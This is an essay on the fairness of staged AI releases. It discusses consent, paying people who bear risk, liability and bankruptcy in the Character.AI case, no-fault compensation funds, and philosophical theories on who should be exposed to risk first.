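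The usual reply is that refusing to let poor people accept such an offer is paternalistic and leaves them worse off. If the residents of Ignace prefer a repository with jobs to no repository and no jobs, outsiders who forbid it take away their preferred option and give them nothing in return. The residents are adults who spent more than a decade studying the question, and they probably know more about nuclear waste than most of those outsiders.

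The reply is a convincing reason not to ban such agreements, but it doesn't show that they are fair, because a person can validly accept an unfair offer. A stranded driver can sensibly pay $1,000 for a tow and still be exploited by the tow-truck owner. So the objection applies better to whoever makes the offer than to the people who accept it. One remedy is to improve what people get if they say no. NWMO did this on a small scale by giving C$400,000 to communities that had completed an early round of studies, including those it then ruled out. Larger payments raise further problems, and a Swiss survey found that offering people money to host nuclear waste can reduce their support for it.

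The same reasoning applies to someone who confides in an experimental health chatbot because she can't afford a doctor. Banning her from the trial might leave her with no advice at all. But if a developer offers the trial free and charges for a better-tested version, it is using her lack of money to recruit her. If it offered her both versions at the same price, her decision to join the trial would be better evidence that she wanted to.

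### What local people can decide about AI

On 3 November 2026, Americans had an unusual chance to vote on part of the AI industry. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) puts the number of states at 13. Both accounts report that the industry lost almost everywhere. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

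Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that residents started more than half of the measures through citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters opposed data centres overall. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, shows that the measures varied more than Mahoney's description of them as bans or halts to planned projects suggests. Five of the Ohio communities he lists banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. A Wisconsin measure comes closest to a standing right of consent, because it requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

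Councils can act too. In October 2026 Raleigh, North Carolina, voted 7–1 to pause approvals of certain large data centres for six months, according to Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*. They also found that people struggle to get the information they need to give good consent, since figures such as a particular site's water use are often unavailable. They asked ten people to judge a hypothetical project using a map and documents, and gave five of them an AI assistant as well. Those without the assistant tended to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, while those with it generally accepted its answers and checked few of the sources. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but the difficulty is probably common.

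These votes gave residents power over noise, water and land, but not over the AI systems themselves. People in Granville, Ohio, can keep a data centre out and will still get every new chatbot at the same time as everyone else. If well-organised towns are the ones that refuse, developers may turn to less organised ones, as waste companies did.

Most American cities can't refuse driverless cars, even though the cars are physically present on their streets. Texas has barred its cities from regulating them since 2017. In California the state decides, and in August 2023 its utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to approve unlimited paid robotaxi service in San Francisco, although city officials objected because the cars had been obstructing fire crews. New York City has more power, and Waymo needed a city permit before it could begin testing there in 2025 with a specialist behind the wheel.

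There is a case for deciding at state level. If every town could refuse, a car might be legal on one side of a street and illegal on the other, and people who would benefit from safer roads could lose out because of their neighbours' fears. But a state could set common safety rules and still let cities help decide where and when testing starts.

The EU's new Article 60a, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, also places the decision above city level by letting each member state choose whether to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and some other products. A state that permits them must ensure that its authorities cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including obstacles to using public infrastructure. The article keeps most of Article 60's protections, including consent from test subjects, but drops the requirement that the company be able to reverse the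 system's decisions. Dropping it is realistic because a collision can't be reversed, but this removes a safeguard from the tests that most endanger bystanders. A pedestrian would also have trouble showing that she was a test subject whose consent the company needed.

### Who could speak for a language group or for teenagers

NWMO knew whom to ask for consent because Ignace had a council and Wabigoon Lake had a government. No comparable body represents the people who use a chatbot in Swahili. They live in several countries, and many also speak another language. A government could consent on behalf of its own citizens, but it may care little about a minority language or even be hostile to its speakers.

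Some language groups have organisations that can negotiate for them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of recorded Māori speech and refused to hand it over to large technology companies, saying its community should decide how to use it. But Te Hiku had something the companies wanted, whereas a group that objects to a weakly tested chatbot can only refuse to use it, which may matter very little to the developer. For most languages, the nearest substitute would be a panel of people who use the system in that language. The panel could tell a developer which risks its members would accept, but it could not consent on behalf of speakers who never chose it.

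Parents are the obvious representatives for teenagers. US rules on medical research generally require a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. They also restrict research that offers the child no direct benefit and carries more than minimal risk. A developer could similarly require both parent and teenager to agree before the teenager uses an early release. Requiring a parent's permission has the same weakness as parental controls. A teenager who asks a chatbot about abuse at home, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it, may be safest if her parents never see the conversation, and a permission form could stop her from asking.

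A youth panel could explain such problems to a developer better than parents can, but its members would probably be confident teenagers with time to spare. Organisations that work with young people in crisis know more about the teenagers who are unlikely to join. They could advise on which safeguards must exist before minors get access and could argue for delay, but a 15-year-old cannot vote them out if they get it wrong.

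## Whether paying those at risk makes it fair

A developer that cannot get consent from everyone it puts at risk can still pay them. Van de Poel's last condition requires compensation when a developer cannot reverse harm it has caused.

### Why those who profit should pay

The usual argument is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm that results. Payment repairs some of the damage and gives the company a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a company that gave all 100 million people access one day before the repair caused about 330 additional harms. If each harm costs its victim $10,000, the victims lose $3.3 million in total. The company bears none of that loss unless it has to compensate them, in which case it must weigh the $3.3 million against the customers it might lose by waiting.

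Payment would also be cheap compared with what staging saves. The first million users suffered 100 harms in the month before the repair, which caused $1 million of damage. Staging spared the other 99 million people 9,900 harms, or $99 million of damage. Those 99 million people could cover the first users' $1 million by paying about one cent each.

Under a standard test in economics, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they pay nothing. The staged release passes this test easily. But a user who has lost $10,000 gains nothing from the fact that others could have covered her loss. The test measures only the total gain, so it doesn't address the early cohort's complaint about who gets it. When full compensation would take a cent from each later user, a developer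 can hardly argue that it is too expensive.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why we shouldn't let people violate one another's rights whenever they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One of his answers is that the victim loses the chance to bargain for a share of the gain. Suppose a woman would let a developer's agent read her letters for as little as $20, and access to them is worth $100 to the developer. If the developer asks first, they will settle on a price between $20 and $100. If it reads the letters and compensates her afterwards, it pays $20 and keeps the entire $80 gain.

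His other answer is about fear. If anyone were allowed to break your arm as long as they paid for it, you would be afraid even if nobody ever did, and no payment to the actual victims would cover your fear. This argument seems weaker for AI, because a person who doesn't know that an agent reads her letters can't be afraid of it, though the bargaining argument still applies to her.

Nozick allowed some risks to be imposed without prior consent, because ordinary life would stop if every risk required it. He also thought that a society that bans a risky activity must compensate people whom the ban seriously disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive. A blind user who needs an agent to operate websites might have a similar claim against a government that delayed the agent's release, but someone who only wanted help organizing their email would not.

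### Paying for the risk or for the harm

A developer could pay everyone who bears a risk, or only those it harms. If each of the first million users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10,000 in the first month, the expected loss is $1 per user. The developer could give every user $1, or give $10,000 to each of the 100 people harmed. Both options cost $1 million, but under the first, the people harmed each receive only $1 toward a $10,000 loss.

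Paying for harm after it happens therefore directs the money to the people who were harmed. It also rewards the developer for being careful throughout the release, because each harm it prevents saves it $10,000. A fee paid in advance doesn't do this, because the developer can't recover any of it by being careful later.

When a developer pays people in advance for taking a risk, they can refuse the offer, and nobody has to prove later what caused a loss. But the right fee is hard to set because the developer doesn't know the risk. After a month in which 3,000 employees came to no harm, each employee's monthly risk could still be anything up to 1 in 1,000, so the right monthly fee for a possible $10,000 loss could be anything from nothing to $10. Advance payment also excludes most third parties, because the developer can't identify them beforehand.

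Wages for dangerous work pay people for bearing risk. The labellers in Nairobi received a very small payment of this kind, but several said they lacked proper care after the work had hurt them. Someone who takes on a serious risk may need both payment and care.

### When an offer of money lowers support

Offering people money to accept a burden can make them less willing to accept it, which suggests that payment does not necessarily make the burden fair in their eyes. *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996) reports interviews with 305 residents of a Swiss area that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste repository. When asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay each resident between $2,175 and $6,525 a year, and support fell to 24.6%.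 In an article the following year, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee reported that only one of the people who had refused changed their mind when the interviewers raised the offer.

The 1996 study gives two explanations. One is a bribe effect, in which people think safety and duty should decide the matter, so accepting cash feels corrupt. The other is that payment displaces a civic motive. Some residents were willing to take the waste because it had to go somewhere and they wanted to do their part for the country. Once money was involved, they could no longer see their consent that way.

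The "old lady" is from a play by Friedrich Dürrenmatt, in which a rich woman offers a poor town a fortune to kill one of its residents. The townspeople refuse in disgust, but gradually persuade themselves to accept. Frey and his colleagues predicted that support for an unwanted facility might similarly return as people got used to the offer and found reasons to take it. If so, a developer that keeps an offer open may eventually get consent, but that consent would be poor evidence that the offer was fair, since the townspeople also came to accept theirs.

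Simple algebra shows how money can backfire. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, adapt a model from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in which a resident chooses her level of support *s* to maximise

u(s) = p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s).

Here *p(s)* is the chance that the project goes ahead, *b* is her benefit from it, *e* is the harm it does her, *r* is the payment, *m* is her satisfaction at doing the right thing, and *c* is the effort of supporting it. Suppose a little more support from her raises the project's chances by 2 percentage points. Paying her an extra €100 then makes that support worth €2 more to her. If the €100 also reduces the satisfaction she gets from giving that support by €5, she will support the project less. Payment raises her support only when it adds more to the expected payment from supporting the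 project than it takes away from her satisfaction.

Simora and colleagues tested this by asking about 7,000 German households to vote in a hypothetical referendum on new overhead power lines nearby. They randomly assigned each household a proposal with no payment, a yearly payment to the household, or a yearly payment to the community that had to be spent on nature conservation.

| Offer per household per year | Voted yes: paid to the household | Voted yes: paid to the community |
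|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| €250 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| €500 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Only the drops in support for household payments of €100 and €250 were statistically significant. None of the effects was significant once the researchers left out city dwellers, who are the least likely to get a new power line. So the evidence that payments reduced support is not very strong, but there was no sign that they increased it. Among people who voted no after an offer, 10% said the sum was too low, while 37% took the offer as a sign that something was wrong with the project.

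By contrast, economic incentives reduced free-riding in an experiment published by the University of St Gallen. In *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) found that the prospect of a waste repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power, which suggests that some had been free-riding, wanting the electricity without the waste.

Recent Swiss surveys also seem to show more support for payment. In autumn 2023, 66% of people across Switzerland and 68% in Nördlich Lägern, the region chosen for a repository, said they would accept one in their own region, according to Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*. Nagra, which wants to build the repository, paid for the survey. The polling institute's account, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024), adds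 that 71% nationally and 64% in the region agreed that the host region should get a reward if it was not excessive.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The 1996 Swiss study asked the same people both questions in succession, which may have exaggerated the change by prompting them to show that they could not be bought. The German study asked each household only one question and found a fall of about 5 points, compared with 26 in the Swiss study, so the Swiss figure is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect. Bonev and colleagues measured support for nuclear power, and a person might support it more if paid to live near the waste but still vote against a particular site. The 2023 survey asked whether a region deserved a reward, but did not offer anyone a sum of money. Swiss cantons had also lost their veto over repositories by then, so some respondents may have said they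 accepted a repository because they knew they could not stop it.

People at risk may still be owed compensation. The studies measure whether money persuades people to agree, and a company can owe compensation to someone who did not agree. It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to AI. A subscriber who tries an agent is seldom doing a civic duty, and software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws without offending them. The warning effect seems more likely to apply. Someone offered $50 to join a pilot may well ask what could go wrong, and she should ask if the risk is real.

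### Who pays for harm from AI now

In practice the law mostly deals with payment after harm, and in Europe it is about to become more generous. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim without showing that the maker was careless. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it was used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that was not used for professional purposes at all. People who are not customers, such as pedestrians, can also claim. The maker cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service.

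The directive still excludes much of the harm an agent might cause, because it does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy as such. A subscriber may have a claim if an agent deletes her family photographs, but not if it wastes $300 of her money on a ticket. Her sister has no claim under the directive if the agent forwards the sister's private letter. Other laws may help them.

The law also lets a maker escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers justify early release by saying that some faults appear only in use. If a court agreed that a particular fault was of this kind, the people who revealed it could go unpaid, even though they are the ones most like research subjects. Anyone harmed by the same fault later could claim, because by then the developer would know about it. The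 defence is narrow because it depends on the best knowledge available anywhere. A developer could not use it for a fault like Grok's, which an afternoon of testing would have found. EU countries may also remove the defence for some kinds of product.

American law is less settled. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that she could pursue claims treating the app as a defective product. The case was settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In an ordinary negligence claim, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that it did what its rivals do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat with no working radio. Few tugboats had one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that the owner lost. By that reasoning, a developer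 that skipped a cheap test for a serious fault could not excuse itself by showing that nobody else ran the test.

Terms of service reduce what users can recover. In 2025, OpenAI's terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For the same harm, someone on a $200-a-month plan could in principle recover up to $2,400, and someone on the free plan up to $100. Courts do not always enforce such limits, especially for injuries. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her son's case into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100, though the company denied asserting that limit. People who never accepted the terms are not normally bound by them, so in this respect a bystander is better off than a user.

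Insurers are also wary. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, has offered insurers clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover, though a few specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures. The caution makes sense because insurers depend on losses being mostly independent, as fires in different bakeries are, and a faulty update can harm every customer of a model at once.

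### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant usually has to show that the system more likely than not caused her harm, and for some kinds of harm that may be impossible even when the system is dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people would have a breakdown each year anyway, and a flattering chatbot raises this to 14. The chatbot then causes 4 of the 14 breakdowns, or 29%. On those figures alone, none of the 14 people could show that the chatbot probably caused their breakdown, so the developer would pay nothing to the four people the chatbot harmed. If the chatbot raised the number to 25, it would cause 60% of the breakdowns, and all 25 people could win, including the ten who would have had a breakdown anyway.

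Chatbot cases have better evidence than most pollution claims because there is a record of every word. A transcript of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager is better evidence about that case than any statistical average. But the developer holds most of the other evidence, including its test results and what its staff knew. Kierans and colleagues argue that this secrecy makes it hard to establish liability at all. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In early 2025, the EU abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to bring claims based on a company's carelessness,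 including some for losses that the product rules don't cover.

Early users who are harmed will also rarely have statistics to support their claims, because a pilot of 1,000 people is too small to reveal most increases in risk.

### What the bankruptcy of Character.AI left for claimants

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it runs out of money. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and in October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with $50 million to $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

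Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month. It might have failed even without any lawsuits, and its victims would then have been no better off.

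On 2 December Character.ai announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had bid just over $32 million at auction for the app, the brand and the AI models, and that Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

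The families who sued early are in the best position. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the families got or how much Google paid. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that Garcia's case was formally dismissed in October, the month of the bankruptcy.

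Families whose suits were still open have a much weaker claim on the company. A bankruptcy filing normally halts such suits, and people with injury claims join the unsecured creditors, who are paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $10 million were left for unsecured creditors with $100 million in claims, a family with a valid $5 million claim would get $500,000. The real figures are not yet known. These families may recover more from the company's insurers, or from Google if they can show that it shared responsibility.

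The families probably cannot pursue claims against the new owner. Character.AI is asking to sell its assets free of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Before the auction, Smirks and Pangs signed a contract that required the court to find it not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Such terms can be defended because buyers pay more for a business without lawsuits attached, which leaves more for its creditors. The company's banker blamed litigation and regulation for deterring bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). But a higher price helps the families only if money remains after the creditors ahead of them are paid.

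People who have not yet connected an injury with the chatbot are worst placed to claim compensation, because bankruptcy courts set a deadline for claims and harm such as dependence can take years to recognise. Character.ai maintains that its 163 million users are not creditors and planned to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). That is reasonable for the great majority, who have lost nothing, but a former user with a real claim could easily miss the notice.

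Some of the people who profited had already been paid. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology, brought its founders back to Google and bought out its investors. Garcia sued two months later. There had been plenty of money to compensate people, but most of it was paid out before anyone made a claim. Larger developers are less likely to go bankrupt, though many also lose money, and a start-up that copies their methods may have very few assets at stake.

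### Insurance and no-fault funds

One remedy is to require developers to show before release that they can pay for harm. California requires any company testing driverless cars on its roads to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Insurance still pays if the developer goes bankrupt, up to the limit of the policy. It can also encourage caution earlier than a lawsuit would, because an insurer may charge more for a system with poor safeguards or refuse to cover it, and a developer without cover could not release. But victims still have to prove their case, and insurers have no record of losses from which to set a price for a really new system. If they refused to cover any developer, the requirement would in effect ban release.

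A no-fault fund removes most of the need for proof. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market and threatening the supply of vaccines. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease prevented, pays for the fund. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Someone whose injury matches the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, unless the government can show another cause. Others can still claim but must prove causation. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion. In return, people must apply to it before suing a manufacturer, and the law bars some suits altogether.

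Vaccines resemble AI in one way, because they also protect many people and badly harm a few. A fund that all users pay into would let later users compensate the early cohort, as in the one-cent example, and would still exist if any one developer closed. It could also cover third parties.

The hard part is writing the table of covered injuries. Medical researchers could write one for vaccines because they had studied vaccine injuries for years. A similar table might work for deleted files, mistaken purchases and robotaxi collisions, where the cause is usually plain. But if the table included depression caused by a chatbot, the fund would, for now, have to pay many people whose depression had other causes or turn away many whom the chatbot had harmed. A flat tax also charges careless and careful developers the same amount, although the fund could vary the charge based on each developer's record.

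New products can fall outside even a well-designed scheme. COVID-19 vaccines, which people first took under emergency authorisation, come under a separate programme that has a one-year deadline for claims and allows no appeal to a court. By 2025 it had paid fewer than 100 of more than 13,000 claims. Many of the other claims were undecided or may have been weak, but people who took the newest vaccines had poorer cover than those who took familiar ones.

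Nuclear power combines the two approaches. Under a 1957 law, each US reactor operator buys insurance, and all the operators must contribute to a common pool if an accident at one reactor costs more than its operator's policy covers. Kierans and colleagues point out that the law also caps total liability, even though the damage could exceed the cap. For AI, compulsory insurance could cover ordinary claims, and a pool could cover claims against insolvent developers and faults that harm thousands of people at once. The pool would also give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' mistakes.

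### What money cannot repair

Nozick defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off, which is impossible for someone who has died. Her family can receive money for their own loss, but nobody can pay her. Payment also cannot fully undo the harm to a teenager who spent two years confiding in a chatbot and neglecting her friends, or to a woman whose altered photograph strangers have saved. They may still need money for treatment or legal help, and a company that cannot repair an injury completely still owes what it can pay.

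Some remedies go beyond money. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened in the Character.AI case, and the judge was asked in a filing on 20 November to keep certain sensitive data, and models trained on them, out of the sale. The company has promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, but deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model learned from them, and the models are part of the sale. Jones explains that the Federal Trade Commission has previously ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including data from children. Destroying the models in this case would not repair the harm to the child, but it would stop other people from profiting from it.

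Paying for a harm can also weaken the sense that causing it was wrong. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy, and they kept doing so after the fines ended. A developer that knows it will owe $10,000 for each injury may likewise treat injuries as a business expense and launch early if it expects the revenue to cover them. That may be acceptable when the harm is a lost file or a wasted ticket, but if the likely harm is a death, the developer should not be free to proceed just because it can afford to pay.

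## Fair ways to decide who is exposed first

A developer that can afford to pay for injuries must still justify risking them, and must separately justify exposing one group before another. Philosophers have long argued about when someone may put some people at risk for the good of many. Four of their answers apply to staged releases, and they lead to different advice about how to choose the first users.

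### The least total harm

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the least expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results for everyone. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the best argument for this rule before rejecting it. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Luck evens out over so many accidents, so about 100 more people will actually die each year if belts are optional.

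The argument is weaker for rare events. If one option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one, the first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know which would kill fewer people on this occasion. The comparison between the road regulator and a developer with millions of users holds for common faults, but not for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

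Hansson's main objection concerns who bears the harm. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If she releases the gas outdoors, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten probably will. Under the rule, she should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks she could rationally refuse, because sending him in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. *So severe and close restraint* describes the general form of this complaint, which critics make against cost–benefit analysis. They object that adding up benefits allows a government to sacrifice some people's interests for others' greater gain, when it should be able to justify its policy to everyone affected.

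### Complaints judged beforehand

Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, starts from that demand. An act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf and can't add their complaints together, so no number of headaches outweighs one death. But contractualists have to decide how strong a person's complaint is when she might not suffer the harm.

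In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the ex ante answer, which discounts each person's complaint by how unlikely the harm was beforehand. In Frick's main example, which Rüger describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
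- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name.

Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, even though Vaccines 2 and 3 would each leave about 1,000 children dead. He asks what someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose. If, as Rüger suggests, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1, which would leave Ann with a paralysed leg, is worth 8 to her. Vaccine 2, which gives her a 99.9% chance of full health, is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same calculation applies to every other child, so a government that picks Vaccine 2 can tell each family, including the bereaved ones, that it did what was best for their child given what it knew. If it picked Vaccine 3,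 it could not say this to the 1,000 families whose children the vaccine was certain to fail.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante answer because it seemed to permit terrible rules, such as a law that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether they agree or not. Everyone's prospects might improve under this law, since everyone would gain from the medical progress and hardly anyone would be picked. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes Frick's reply, the decomposition test. When a rule works through several steps, people must be able to justify each step to everyone affected at the time they take it. The random draw might pass this test, but forcing the experiment on the person picked would not.

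By this test, choosing the first users by a fair lottery isn't enough to justify exposing them to risk. The developer can justify the release to them on the day they get access if the product is worth the risk to them. But a stranger whose letters the agent reads gets nothing in return, and choosing the users by lottery doesn't help her.

Rüger objects that the ex ante answer makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 made of thick glass, which will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary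 box, so a shot at that box gives each an expected well-being of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. Frick's theory then implies that you should let one hostage die to spare 25 a fairly minor injury, even though only what you can see has changed.

Many software faults resemble the opaque boxes. If an agent corrupts every inbox above a certain size, the victims are fixed before launch, and the harm seems random only because the developer doesn't know whose inboxes are that big. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance about who will suffer. Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist. Frick would allow a government to use a vaccine without identifying the doomed children if the test for finding them was very expensive. A developer could use the same defense if a fault was expensive to trace,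 but not if it could have traced the fault in an afternoon.

### Complaints judged by what happens

Ex post contractualists judge complaints by how people's lives turn out. Suikkanen recounts a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that supports this view. A hundred labourers are about to till a field containing one mine, which will seriously injure one of them. Only you can remove it, but doing so will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If complaints are judged beforehand, each labourer's 1% risk of injury counts for a tenth as much as your pneumonia, so you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is wrong because you know that the mine will injure somebody, and not knowing who is no reason to care less about that person. Likewise, if a large release gives each of a million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, it is practically certain that somebody will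 be harmed.

This way of judging complaints seems to forbid too much. It favours Vaccine 1, which disables a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. It might also rule out aviation and bridge-building, which are practically certain to kill someone. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried concludes that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name. She argues that the others would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk.

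Suikkanen suggests a compromise in which people can object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they faced. A man who survives someone else's game of Russian roulette has a complaint even though the gun didn't fire. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the certainty of paralysis counts heavily against Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 2 can be the better choice. But the weight can be adjusted to make the theory fit almost any verdict.

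Suppose the money needed to rescue one trapped miner could instead cut other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, Frick would rescue the trapped man, whose complaint is much stronger than any of theirs. With 1,000, the rescue would mean about 20 more deaths among the others. Frick accepts that at some number we should let the trapped man die, and that contractualism needs a separate concern for total well-being to explain why. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could appeal to the same concern. On either version of contractualism, a developer can't ignore total well-being when the difference is large.

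### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people unless they have a good enough reason, and he looks for a rule for what counts as one. Total benefits that exceed total risks aren't enough, because the benefits may all go to somebody else. But if every risk had to bring you a greater benefit, you could stop strangers from driving, since their journeys do nothing for you. He therefore allows people to exchange risks, as when you and I each accept the risk from the other's driving. The exchange can also be indirect, as when you live near a factory whose products you don't use, while people near another factory bear the risk of making the things you buy.

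An exchange can leave everyone better off and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore argues that exposing a person to risk is acceptable only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". This rule still allows the risks of ordinary life, but it requires a company to show why it may expose each person, as well as why the risk is worth taking.

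The weakness is that Hansson leaves others to specify what "equitable" means. A developer could claim that its early users are in a fair system because they benefit from tests on other people, and nobody could check this without a record of who went first in each release. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a way to start checking, by asking who decides on a risk from an AI system, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. In the Chrome pilot, Anthropic decided, the company and its subscribers benefited, and the subscribers' correspondents were exposed without deciding or benefiting. Douglas and colleagues warn that people who depend on others' decisions in this way are at risk of domination.

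### One release, judged four ways

Suppose 1 million of a system's 100 million users go first, and each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm before the developer repairs the fault. About 100 of them suffer harm. If the developer draws the million by lot, each user's chance of harm before the draw is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million. If it picks one group, such as the residents of one region, each of them faces a 1 in 10,000 risk and everyone else faces none at this stage.

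Now suppose each failure harms people in the chosen group twice as much, perhaps because they have no savings. If an ordinary harm counts as 1 unit, theirs counts as 2. If they go first, the 100 victims suffer 200 units of harm in total. In a lottery, they would make up about 1% of the people drawn, so about one of the 100 victims would come from the group and the total would be about 101 units.

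| View | Lottery or chosen group, if harms are equal | If the chosen group suffers twice the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | No difference, since 100 people suffer either way | Lottery is better: 101 units against 200 |
| Ex ante contractualism | Lottery is better: the strongest complaint is about a 1 in a million risk, not 1 in 10,000 | Lottery is better, again by a factor of 100 |
| Ex post contractualism | No difference, since each victim suffers the same harm either way | Lottery is better, because it may spare everyone in the group the double harm |
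| Hansson's rule | Depends on who carries other risks and who gets the benefits | Choosing the group needs a much stronger justification |

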